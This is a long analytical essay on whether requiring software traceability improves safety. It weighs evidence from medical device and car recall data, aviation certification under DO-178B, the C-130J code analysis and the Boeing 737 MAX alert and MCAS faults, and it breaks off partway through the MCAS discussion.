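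Outcomes in regulated industries are better evidence about the effect of requiring traceability, which is the more practical question for lawmakers. When results disappoint, supporters of tracing can fairly say that companies never did it properly. But researchers at Dagstuhl observed that the problems Gotel and Finkelstein had described some 20 years earlier persisted. Lawmakers can require complete trace records but have no direct way to make companies keep them, so the likely effect of a new rule depends on what companies would deliver in response.

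## Recall statistics for medical devices and cars

US regulators publish the recalls of medical devices and cars that manufacturers report to them. If the duty to keep trace links prevents failures, even when the links are partial and late, those records should show some sign of it. The figure that most favours traceability comes from an old FDA analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998. The FDA attributed 242 of the recalls (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the manufacturer introduced the defect in a change made after the software was first produced and distributed.

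Trace links should help most with changes to a shipped product, since the original team has often moved on. In Mäder and Egyed's maintenance experiment, links cut wrong solutions by about half, from 50 to 26 per hundred tasks. If links had the same effect on the changes behind the 192 recalls, manufacturers would have avoided about 90 of them, which is 38% of the software recalls but only 3% of all device recalls in those years. The estimate is generous because it assumes that none of the engineers had usable links and that every faulty change was a mistake of the kind that links prevent.

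The FDA's 79% figure shows when the defects were introduced, but without a count of updates it can't show that changes are unusually dangerous. If a device ships once and then receives nine updates, and each of the ten releases is equally likely to introduce a defect, changes would account for 90% of the defects even though changing the software was no riskier than writing it.

### Types of fault behind the recalls

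In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn (2001) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology classified software recalls by the type of fault behind them. They had 383 recalls from 1983 to 1997, 342 of which were described in enough detail to classify. Logic faults, such as improper limits or badly handled combinations of conditions, made up 43%, and calculation faults 24%. Only 6% fell under "change impact", meaning that someone changed the software without examining what the change would affect. Requirements faults made up 4% and missing functions 3%.

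The 6% and 79% figures differ largely because the two teams counted different things. If an engineer updating the infusion pump retypes the bubble limit as 500 instead of 50, the FDA counts a defect introduced by a change. Wallace and Kuhn would count a logic fault, because they put improper limits in that category. They classified a faulty change to a counting algorithm as a calculation fault because it caused no problems elsewhere. Strictly defined change errors are a narrower group than the FDA's category, but their share is probably above 6%, since many of the descriptions lacked detail. The true share could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

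The 4% for requirements is probably too low as well. Wallace and Kuhn (1999) explain in *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data* that the descriptions usually did not go back to the source of the problem. When a device mishandled two simultaneous events, the cause might have been a requirement that never mentioned them together, but it was generally recorded as a logic fault. Trace links do little against wrong requirements, so this uncertainty affects any estimate of how many of the recalls tracing could have prevented.

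Wallace and Kuhn also suggested ways to prevent each class of fault. They call traceability analysis a prerequisite for change impact analysis, and their printed examples include tracing as a remedy in five classes that together make up 16% of the faults. For logic and calculation faults, which make up 67%, the suggested remedies in the examples are design reviews, code reading and tests. They add that many logic faults arose because developers misunderstood how functions interact, and that a traceability map in regular use can expose inconsistencies. These suggestions are expert judgment about what would have helped. The recall data did not show which methods the manufacturers had used, so some of these devices may have had a decent trace record.

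Another of their findings suggests a weakness in the trace matrix. In 109 of the 342 cases, the description was specific enough to work out what test would have exposed the fault, and all but three of those faults needed at most two conditions to occur together. One ventilator, for instance, could fail when its altitude setting was zero and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. A row in the matrix is full once its requirement has a test, so a ventilator maker could test altitude and flow separately and leave no empty cells without ever trying the two settings together. Wallace and Kuhn estimate that covering every pair of settings would take only 180 tests for a device with 20 inputs of ten settings each.

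None of the failures studied had caused a death or serious injury, so the results are about defects and don't show whether tracing would have prevented harm.

### What the newer cause codes show

The FDA's public database now gives a cause for each recall, so the old analysis should be easy to repeat. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) counted 43,100 recalls of devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which is open to devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Six of the cause codes concern software, and they cover 3,715 of these recalls, or 9%.

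Software caused an unusually large share of recalls of devices that use AI, 75 of 162 (46%). Manufacturers were still investigating another 37, and without those the share would be 60%. The share doesn't measure how often AI-enabled devices fail, and it would be high for any device that consists mostly of software, because little else can go wrong.

Two of the six codes concern changes. "Software design change" has 157 recalls and "software change control" has 126, which together make up just under 8% of the 3,715. If the 79% from the FDA's older analysis still held, about 2,900 would have come from changes. The difference doesn't show that manufacturers have learned to control their changes, by tracing them or otherwise, because the two figures measure different things. The older analysis classified defects by when they entered the software, while a cause code records what went wrong. "Software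 design", which covers 3,103 recalls, fits a design mistake in an update just as well as one in the original product. If the pump's engineers lower the bubble limit for infants and overlook a second place in the code that uses it, "software design" and "software design change" would both be defensible.

Manufacturers also mostly choose the codes themselves. According to Chen and colleagues, the analysis and conclusion come primarily from the manufacturer's own quality system, and the FDA checks that the reasoning makes sense. A company may have some reason to prefer a code for a design mistake over one that suggests it lost control of its changes. Codes that don't identify a cause ("other", "under investigation", "pending" and "unknown") account for 26% of the 43,100.

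Recall figures are also hard to interpret because they may count different things. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, that manufacturers started between 736 and 865 device recalls a year from 2020 to 2024. Even 865 a year for 27 years would total only about 23,000, so the 43,100 are probably database entries. A recall that covers many products can have several entries.

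### Recalls of high-risk devices

Most serious recalls of high-risk devices seem to stem from problems that existed before approval. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, studied 193 devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35.2%) had had a serious recall, at a median of 2.6 years after approval. Causes that predated approval accounted for 71.7% of the recalls and later causes for 10.6%. The most common reasons were problems of design or selection (37.2%). Craven (2026) summarises the results in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

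If a fault was already in the design when the FDA approved the device, neither the manufacturer nor the reviewers had found it with the documents they had. This is some evidence that thorough documentation doesn't catch most design errors. It is weak evidence about trace links, because 72% of the devices were implants, the recalls were not limited to software, and the researchers didn't examine trace records.

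The figures also look different from the FDA's old 79%, but a device that is mostly hardware has fewer opportunities for change. Recall risk seems higher among devices that do change. *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements, study suggests* (Schmitt, 2023) reports on a study that linked supplements, the applications a manufacturer files to modify an approved high-risk device, to about a 30% higher risk of recall. This is consistent with changes introducing errors, although complicated devices probably need more modifications and fail more often anyway.

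### Cars and remote updates

The table below shows yearly totals from the *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), published by the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The last column counts vehicles in recalls that a remote update fixed partly or fully, so some owners may still have had to visit a dealer.

| Year | Vehicle recalls | Vehicles recalled (millions) | In recalls with a remote fix (millions) |
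|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 987 | 28.9 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 932 | 31.0 | 5.2 |
| 2023 | 894 | 34.8 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 950 | 29.4 | 6.8 |
| 2025 | 891 | 29.3 | 4.4 |

Over the five years, recalls with a remote fix covered about 21 million vehicles, or 14% of the total. Tesla accounted for three quarters of these vehicles in 2024, and Ford for more than half in 2025.

Recalls caused by software are harder to count. Todd Warren, a consultant to the car industry, counts every recall whose description or remedy mentions software. He notes in *Software-Related Recalls and the Auto Industry's Ongoing Evolution* (2024) that carmakers often use software to correct a fault that lies elsewhere, as when Toyota changed its software after floor mats had caused unwanted acceleration. On this definition, Warren's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, published by AutoSoftToday, counts 232 software recalls in 2025,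 covering 17.9 million vehicles. The same website's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* gives 202 for 2025. The firm Recall Masters found 119 recalls for software defects, covering 8.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026). By these counts, software was involved in 13% to 26% of the year's vehicle recalls.

In the first quarter of 2026, AutoSoftToday counted 39 software recalls covering about seven million vehicles, and 82% of those vehicles were in recalls with a remote fix. In May, the share was only 15%, according to AutoSoftToday's *May 2026 Automotive Software Recall Summary*.

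Repeat recalls are the closest equivalent in the car data to the FDA's count of faulty changes. Warren found that 31 of the 232 software recalls in 2025 (13.4%) involved a second or later attempt at a repair. AutoSoftToday attributes 42% of the failed repairs to software updates that missed the root cause, often because engineers had not fully understood or tested interactions between systems. Another 18% were remote updates that did not install properly or created new problems. Some of these look like change errors, and good links between modules might have caught a few, but links would not have helped where engineers misjudged the cause from the start. In one case, several software updates failed to fix a fire risk from cracked fuel injectors.

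Reversing cameras are a more awkward case for traceability. Warren counted 45 recalls in 2025 that cited a missing or faulty camera image or the federal standard that requires one. Every carmaker selling in the United States knows this written requirement, and it is easy to link to a test. The failures typically come from software crashes and poor integration between the camera and other systems. The companies probably had camera tests that did not reproduce the conditions in which the image disappears, much as the pump's tester passed a faulty pump by using too large a bubble.

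These counts don't separate cars developed under ISO 26262 from other cars, and no published study appears to relate adoption of the standard to recalls. *Other Discussion and Disclaimer*, a chapter in a textbook on automotive safety, notes that ISO 26262 "makes no claim that compliance will avoid safety-related recalls". Automotive World's *ISO 26262 will define and diversify automotive functional safety* credits the standard with impressive results and cites a McKinsey finding that reliability rose 60% from 2010 to 2021 while the complexity of software and electronics quadrupled. But there is no comparison with carmakers that didn't adopt the standard, and reliability might have improved without it.

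### What a recall count leaves out

The rise in car software recalls since ISO 26262 appeared in 2011 doesn't show that the standard made cars worse, because cars also contain far more software than they did. Before 2010 there were fewer than 30 software recalls a year, according to AutoSoftToday, and in 2024 there were 167. The 2024 figure is two to four times the 45 to 80 recalls a year in 2010–2015. If the complexity of car software grew about fourfold over roughly the same years, recalls per unit of software stayed level or fell. The calculation is crude, but it shows that the direction of the trend depends on whether recalls are adjusted for the amount of software, which recall databases don't record.

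A proper measure of exposure would cover how many units are in use, for how long, and how much software they run. Drivers' complaints raise the same problem, because popular models collect more of them than rare ones even if they are no more likely to fail. Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues therefore compare proportions instead of totals in *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*.

Comparing recalls of products under strict and lax rules does not show whether the rules improve safety, because regulators reserve the strict rules for dangerous products. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, compared 28,556 devices and found that those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of those cleared through the 510(k) route. The stricter review is not a plausible explanation for the difference. High-risk devices with a required post-approval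 study also had serious recalls more often than those without one, 40.0% against 22.6%. Presumably the FDA requires these studies when it is worried about a device, and the studies then find problems. A comparison of heavily and lightly traced products would have the same flaw, since standards require the most links where failure would be worst.

Companies and regulators also differ in how readily they issue recalls. Ford set a record for the number of recalls in 2025. In FOX Business' *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts*, the company says that the number of recalled vehicles reflects its intensive strategy to find and fix problems quickly. This explanation serves Ford's interests, but it may be partly right. The number of device recalls in the FDA's most serious class grew 232% from 2020 to 2025, according to an official quoted by Craven (2026) in *MedCon*. The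 agency dislikes the trend but is glad that companies report themselves.

Recall counts also depend on pressure from the regulator. NHTSA influenced 102 of the 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, up from 40 the year before, and those 102 covered half of all the recalled vehicles. Jones and colleagues tested their method on General Motors' ignition switch recalls and found unusual complaint rates, on average, more than seven years before the recalls began, a period when recall counts did not include the defect.

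*Applying STAMP Framework to Analyze Automotive Recalls* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2014), a US Department of Transportation presentation, shows recalls as the last stage of a process that finds a much larger set of problems. Manufacturers find some in testing and in the factory, and others emerge through warranty repairs, complaints and investigations. The presentation warns that recalls may not be representative of all failures on the road, and that analysts may misread the public documents because they vary in technical detail. Of 1,892 light-vehicle recalls, 538 concerned electronic systems, and 315 met the study's definition of a control system malfunction.

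Good trace records can themselves make a recall more likely. Suppose two manufacturers ship infusion pumps with the same wrong bubble limit. One receives a nurse's complaint, traces it to SRS-112, finds which release changed the limit, and can list the hospitals that have that release. It announces a recall and reports a precise cause. The other cannot reproduce the fault, advises the hospital to check its tubing, and happens to correct the limit in a routine update some months later. The first manufacturer protected its patients sooner but has one more recall on record. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that its data omit software updates that manufacturers do not label as recalls.

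Good records may also make a recall smaller, because the manufacturer can identify the affected versions instead of recalling every pump it sold. Traceability could therefore raise the number of recalls and lower the number of recalled units without changing the number of defects.

### The missing comparison

An informative study would start with many products of the same type and risk class. For each, researchers would measure how complete and accurate the trace record was when the regulator approved the product. They would have to do this before any failure, because a company can fill in the matrix afterwards. They would then follow the products for years and model the time to the first serious software recall, in the same multiplicative form as the regression on open-source defects:

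recall rate at a given age = baseline rate at that age × exp(b × completeness + other factors)

The other factors would include the number of units in use, the amount of software, the number of updates and the manufacturer's size. A b of −0.69 would mean that complete tracing halves the recall rate. Because good records can prompt recalls, the researchers would also need outcomes the manufacturer does not control, such as injuries that hospitals report.

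Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used almost this design, but with clinical evidence in place of trace records. They followed 903 AI-enabled devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.2%, nearly three times as high, for those with no information about one. Adjusting for device type and other characteristics reduced the ratio to 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect. A raw difference in recall rates between well-traced and badly traced devices could shrink in the same way.

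A study also needs enough recalls to detect a difference. With two groups of equal size, it needs about 31 / (ln r)² recalls for an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio r between their recall rates. To detect a halving (r = 0.5), it needs about 65 recalls, more than the 43 that Ren and colleagues had. Manufacturers rarely deliver complete links, so the difference to detect would usually be smaller. If complete links halve the recall rate (b = −0.69), the best project in the 2014 audit, which had 37% of its prescribed trace paths, would have a recall rate about 23% lower than a project with none. To detect that difference (r = 0.77), a study needs about 450 recalls, or about 9,500 devices at the recall rate in Ren's data.

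Chen's 3,715 software entries suggest that there have been enough recalls for such a study, even allowing for duplicates. Trace records are harder to get, because manufacturers submit them to the FDA but the public summaries that researchers usually work from do not include them. The audit of ten submissions shows that outsiders can sometimes get access, and reading thousands of files is easier than it used to be. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* describes a system that extracts facts from premarket documents and links them to later reports of hardware, software and human errors. In a sample of 78 devices, the system agreed with human annotators 80% of the time on average for most of the attributes it extracted, while the annotators agreed with one another 86% of the time. Judging whether a trace link is correct is harder than extracting such facts,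 so the accuracy might well be lower.

Carmakers write ISO 26262 into their supply contracts, so there may be few suppliers left that haven't adopted it to use as a comparison. Researchers could instead compare components that suppliers developed before and after adopting the standard, if the suppliers disclosed the dates.

No published study appears to have made either comparison. The FDA is in the best position to do so because it holds both the trace records and the recall reports. It could also examine the trace records closely in a randomly chosen half of new submissions, then compare injuries between the two halves after five or ten years. Careful manufacturers would be equally common in both halves, so a difference could be attributed to the scrutiny.

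## The safety record of certified aircraft software

Supporters of heavy documentation rules find their strongest evidence in aviation. Developers of airliner software must trace requirements to code and tests, and reviewers check their work at set stages. In a workshop paper, *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) pointed out that nobody had ascribed a hull loss (an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair) in passenger service to software failure, with more than 22,000 certified jets in service. Daniels, who runs a company that verifies such software, called this comforting and surprising, but complained that 22 years after DO-178B appeared, there was still no statistical evidence that it works.

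### The record up to 2026

Daniels's claim still holds in 2026 only if read narrowly. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight control software, working as specified, responded to a false sensor reading by pushing the nose down. In late 2025 Airbus told airlines to correct software on thousands of A320-family aircraft after one pitched down in flight, but that fault destroyed no aircraft.

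The narrow reading was already necessary in 2014. Daniels's own example of a typical software incident is a Lufthansa A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The software kept the main braking devices from operating until sensors showed that the aircraft was firmly on the ground, which took several seconds too long on a wet runway. Two people died and the aircraft was written off. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong, so the accident counts as a software failure only if requirement errors do.

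An Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reports that investigators found nothing wrong with the locking mechanism of the fuel switches and were examining the thrust control module. They had not published a full report as of early August 2026, according to aero.de's *Indien* (2026). Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) leaves the crash out because its cause is undetermined. It lists six other hull losses for 2025: a cabin fire, a collision with a helicopter, a hard landing, a runway excursion, an engine that came off the wing, and a landing gear failure. None of its descriptions mentions software.

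Software has also prevented accidents. Half of all aviation deaths once came from accidents in which pilots lost track of their position and flew sound aircraft into the ground. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, credits a software-based warning system with largely eliminating these accidents. On fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass on the pilot's commands and keep the aircraft within safe limits. Airbus' *Accident Rates* puts the rate of loss-of-control accidents, both fatal and non-fatal, 90% lower on these aircraft than on the previous generation. Their rate of fatal accidents from all causes is 0.04 per million flights, about a third of the previous generation's, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). Airbus sells fly-by-wire aircraft, and they are newer than the ones it compares them with. Still,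 any harm their software does must be small compared with the accidents it prevents, or their accident rates would be higher.

### What zero crashes can prove

Suppose that software destroys aircraft at a constant average rate of λ per flight hour. The chance of no such loss in n hours is then e^(−λn). After n hours without a loss, statisticians can rule out with 95% confidence any λ that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

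Boeing counts 1,969 million flight hours on commercial jets from 1959 to 2025, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour on the rate of losses caused by software. Many of those jets carried hardly any software, so this bound makes software look safer than the evidence supports. Fly-by-wire aircraft had made 257 million flights by the end of 2023. At two hours per flight, roughly the average for all jets, that is about 500 million hours, which raises the bound to 6 × 10⁻⁹. At that rate and today's traffic of 78.3 million hours a year, software would cause the loss of an airliner about every two years.

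Regulators ask that a catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, have a probability of around 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby derives this number from a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic conditions apiece, the 100 conditions together must stay near 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 10⁻⁹ each, if none is to occur in the life of the fleet.

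| Flight hours without a loss | 95% upper bound per hour | Compared with 10⁻⁷ (all conditions) | Compared with 10⁻⁹ (one condition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,969 million (all jets since 1959) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 66 times lower | 1.5 times higher |
| 500 million (fly-by-wire, estimated) | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 17 times lower | 6 times higher |
| 10 million (one type, in the derivation) | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 times higher | 300 times higher |

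The record is therefore good evidence that airliners as a group stay well within the overall allowance. It can't confirm that any particular failure condition meets its target, because that would take three billion flight hours without the condition occurring, or 38 years of current world traffic. It also can't confirm that one modest fleet meets the overall allowance, because the fleet could fly its entire life without a loss and still not fly enough hours to show it.

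The bound also depends on what counts as a software loss. Including Warsaw and the two MAX crashes raises the count from zero to three and the bound from 3/n to about 7.8/n. For all jets that is still only 3.9 × 10⁻⁹. But the MAX crashes happened within five months of each other on one new type, whose passengers faced a far higher risk than the pooled figure suggests.

Crashes are a coarse measure of software safety. Rushby looked at less serious events involving software, including several incidents and one accident with serious injuries. The software had flown far fewer than a billion hours, so he put the overall failure rate of recent aircraft software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Most of those failures didn't destroy an aircraft, partly because something or someone else caught them.

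### Why certification seems to work

DO-178B sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could cause. Rushby counts 66 objectives that developers must meet for Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. Level E software can't affect safety and has no objectives. Nearly all the objectives concern correctness, meaning whether the software does what its requirements say. Rushby finds it puzzling that regulators accept more evidence of correctness as proof of a lower failure rate.

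His answer uses an idea from earlier work on software reliability. Call a program perfect if it never suffers a safety failure, however long it runs. This is stricter than correctness, because a program that faithfully follows a bad requirement is correct and imperfect. Leaving aside some complications, the chance of failure then splits into two factors:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(software fails, given that it is imperfect)

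Aircraft certification in effect assumes that flawed software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, so the failure rate depends only on the chance of a flaw. If the clean record showed a failure rate below 10⁻⁹, DO-178B would have to leave less than a one-in-a-billion chance that a Level A program hides a safety flaw. Rushby doubts that any development process is that good. He starts instead from his estimated failure rate of 10⁻⁷ and puts the second factor below 10⁻³ because of the extensive testing of complete systems and aircraft. On those figures, DO-178B may reduce the chance of a flaw only to about 10⁻⁴, and testing that earns no formal credit under the standard accounts for much of the remaining reduction in the failure rate. These orders of magnitude are illustrative, but they show how software could have a superb safety record even if the standard is only good.

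Rushby also lists reasons for the good safety record that have little to do with documents. Investigators examine every accident and incident, and their findings feed into later standards. Airliners resemble one another and change slowly, so a single standard fits them all, which he suspects is less true of medical devices. A few experienced companies do most of the work, and aircraft makers traditionally supervised their suppliers closely. He worried that outsourcing to companies without a safety culture was weakening some of these protections.

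He attributes essentially all flight software failures to improper requirements and none to programming errors. That is the best evidence in aviation for tracing requirements down to code and tests, since those links should help catch implementation errors. But he places the problem between the system requirements and the software requirements, where DO-178B also requires trace links. Developers recorded the connection between the two levels and still got the content wrong, much as the infusion pump's manufacturer could link the bubble limit to its hazard without noticing that the limit was too high for infants.

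The near absence of programming errors is hard to credit to trace links in particular. At Level A, for instance, engineers derive tests from the requirements and measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. They must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the tests leave some code unexercised, either a requirement is missing or the code has no purpose. As with the infusion pump, engineers find the error by running the test, and the trace link only helps them locate that test.

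The effect of trace links on safety is hard to separate from that of other practices, because there is no group of airliners developed without trace links to compare against. Manufacturers follow DO-178B and its successor almost universally, and they adopt tracing together with independent reviews, requirements-based tests and strict version control.

Redundant equipment and pilots also keep software failures out of the accident statistics. If two independent units each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, both will fail in only 1 flight in 100 million. Downer (2017) stresses in *The Aviation Paradox* that real units are seldom fully independent, because a flock of birds can stop both engines and identical copies of a program share every bug. When copies of the software fail together, the crew is the last protection. In 2005 a unit that supplies air data failed on a Boeing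 777 near Perth and upset the aircraft in flight, but the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that the industry has relied on automation less than it supposed and that crews are getting worse at coping when it fails.

### Old designs and long service

John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, goes further than Rushby and argues that formal assessment could not have produced the record even in principle. To demonstrate a billion hours between failures by testing alone, engineers would have to run a system without failure for more than 114,000 years. Instead, they test components and use models of redundancy to multiply the results. Every step requires a judgment about whether the test resembles real flight, and errors that would be trivial elsewhere matter when the claim is one failure in a billion hours.

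Yet jetliners do turn out about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer's explanation is that regulators mostly judge a new aircraft by the service history of its predecessors, and expect similar reliability once they are satisfied that the changes will do no harm. This works because manufacturers are reluctant to change designs. They introduced fly-by-wire controls only after military aircraft had used them for decades. They also study failures in great detail and learn from them. For example, airliners have oval windows because two Comets broke up in 1954 after stress fractures formed at the corners of their rectangular ones.

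Concorde is his test case, since it broke with almost every convention of airliner design. Air France and British Airways flew it from 1976 to 2000 without a fatal crash, but the 14 aircraft in service made only about 50,000 flights in all, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of roughly 60 crashes per million flights. One crash in 2000 then raised the observed rate from zero to about 20 per million, at least ten times that of conventional jets. Boeing's 737 made about 232 million flights over the same period, so its record was much stronger evidence of its crash rate.

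One supersonic aircraft with one accident is weak evidence for a general theory, and Downer's explanation, like the case for DO-178B, lacks a comparison group. In his 2024 essay *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he calls rigorous analysis and oversight vital but argues that they stop helping long before they reach the reliability that jetliners need. He says the remaining gains depend on judgments that outsiders can't fully legislate or audit, such as whether a modification really is a light one.

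Tracing could still have a modest role in Downer's account. To rely on an earlier design's history, engineers have to know exactly what they changed and what else the change affects, and change impact analysis with good trace links should help with that. If Downer is broadly right, though, an industry that copies aviation's documents without its stable designs and billions of flight hours shouldn't expect to match its safety record.

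### The C-130J analysis

Daniels noted that there was no public data on whether software at DO-178B's stricter levels has fewer defects. The closest evidence is an analysis of software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Lockheed was developing the software to DO-178B for civil certification, and the UK Ministry of Defence, the aircraft's launch customer, also required static analysis, which examines code without running it. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (Andy German, 2003) reports that analysts found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software. They also found surprising amounts of dead code (code that can never run). About 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety.

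People often cite the comparison of levels as evidence that the extra work at Level A achieves nothing. Daniels quoted it without reservation in his workshop paper, although he had led one of the analysis teams and knew the comparison's weaknesses. In a mailing-list post, *OpenSSL Bug* (Daniels, 2014), he explains that schedule pressure led suppliers to hand over many programs before formal verification. In *Thorough Test Suite?* (Daniels, 2019), he says this happened with most of the software analysed. Nobody knows how many of the anomalies DO-178B's tests and reviews would have caught later. The same objection applies to the dead code, because the coverage measurements made at the end are partly meant to find it.

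The counts also covered about seven categories of fault, from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents. Daniels examined the worst program, which had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its supplier had never written safety-critical software and had given the job to a single contractor. The reviewer acting for the regulator rejected the program, and Lockheed bought a replacement elsewhere.

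*SPARK*, a Praxis Critical Systems brochure for a programming language, places the analysis after certification, unlike Daniels's account, and reports significant safety-critical errors in code already certified to Level A. Both accounts could be true if they describe different work. Daniels dates his to 1995 and 1996, while *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) cites a 1999 report on the C-130J by Aerosystems, the other company involved. If a later round did find such errors in certified code, Daniels's objection about timing doesn't apply to them. However, Praxis was selling the language, and its brochure gives no numbers for those errors.

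Even clean data on Levels A and B would reveal little about traceability, because the trace links are almost the same at both levels. Level A adds one objective, the demanding test coverage described above, to Level B's 65 and requires more checks by people independent of the developers. Comparing Level C with Level D would be more useful, because developers have to trace down to the code only at Level C and above.

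Daniels accepts some of the findings. The one program written in SPARK, a restricted version of the language Ada that tools can check rigorously, had 4 anomalies per thousand lines, compared with an average of 25 for Ada and between 26 and 167 for C. Anomaly rates varied even more between suppliers than between languages, and the best C programs had lower rates than the worst Ada ones. The SPARK program's advantage may therefore come as much from Lockheed's team as from the language. That team wrote its requirements as precise tables, which engineers could copy into the code as conditions for a tool to check. This links code to requirements much more strongly than a cell in a trace matrix does, because the tool can detect code that contradicts the requirement.

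Daniels proposed an experiment that would give better evidence. One team would verify existing open-source software to Level D. Another would verify the same software to Level C, then do the extra work for Levels B and A. Both would count the defects they found and the effort they spent. If the teams also logged which activity exposed each defect, the results would show how many defects tracing had found. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

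## What trace records could and could not have caught

Nobody has logged which activity exposes each defect across a whole industry. But accident investigators and courts have reconstructed how some faults were missed, and for each of those we can ask what the requirement was, what the engineers built, and whether a better trace record would have exposed the difference. The Boeing 737 MAX is the most useful case because it had two very different faults.

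### A warning that worked on one aircraft in five

A 737 has two vanes on its nose that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If their readings disagree, at least one is wrong, and the pilots see a message called AOA Disagree. Boeing introduced the message in 2006 on the generation of 737s before the MAX, because customers asked for it, and then put it on every new aircraft of that generation, according to the final report on the first MAX crash, as quoted in *US House Transportation Committee Preliminary Report into Boeing 737 MAX*, a mailing-list post.

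The MAX was supposed to have the message too. FAA safety rules did not require it, but it was part of the design that the agency approved. In a letter quoted by the House Transportation Committee Democrats, the FAA's acting head wrote that Boeing therefore had to install a working version on every MAX it produced.

The MAX software showed the alert only if the airline had also bought an optional indicator that displays the angle of attack, so the alert did not work on 80% of the fleet, according to the House investigation summarised in Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. Boeing said in May 2019 that its engineers had discovered this in 2017, a few months after the first deliveries, and that the display software did not correctly meet the requirements for the alert. This was an implementation error, whereas Rushby attributed essentially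 all flight software failures to bad requirements and none to programming. It is a mild exception, because the failure was a missing message.

A matrix row for the alert could have been complete despite the fault, even though trace links are supposed to be good at catching this kind of error. Suppose a tester switches on the optional indicator in a simulated cockpit, feeds in two different vane readings and sees the message appear. The requirement is then linked to its design, its code and a passed test. Only a test with the indicator switched off would expose the fault, and a tester would think to run it only after noticing that "every aircraft" includes those without the option.

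After 2017 a trace record could not have revealed anything more. Boeing postponed the correction until a software update planned for 2020. DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton (2021), three members of the House committee, wrote that Boeing defended the delay by saying that the alert was not a safety issue and that a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf had agreed to it. Boeing meanwhile kept building aircraft that did not match the approved design, and for more than a year it hid this from the FAA, airlines and pilots, according to a later letter from DeFazio and Larsen.

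It is not obvious how much the missing message mattered. The committee's Democrats said they had highlighted it because of lax accountability, not because they thought it was a safety issue. But the Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash listed it among the contributing factors, because the message did not appear when the aircraft flew with a badly calibrated vane. The crew therefore couldn't report it, and the mechanics lost a clue that would have pointed them to the vane.

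### MCAS and the assessment that fell behind

The second fault was in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software that pushed the nose down in both MAX crashes by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The most detailed account of its certification is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions.

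Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where the aircraft might otherwise have failed to meet handling rules. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour close to a stall, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Because a stabiliser has less effect at low speed and has to move further, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it in a single activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

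This change undermined the assumption that had made MCAS look harmless, which was that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a false activation would move it about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing considered manageable. Under the original limit, the movement would have stopped after 2.2 seconds whatever the pilot did. Under the new limit, it could continue for 9.3 seconds unless the pilot intervened. Business Jet Traveler, citing the House investigation, reports that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation in a simulator. By then the stabiliser would have moved the full 2.5 degrees.

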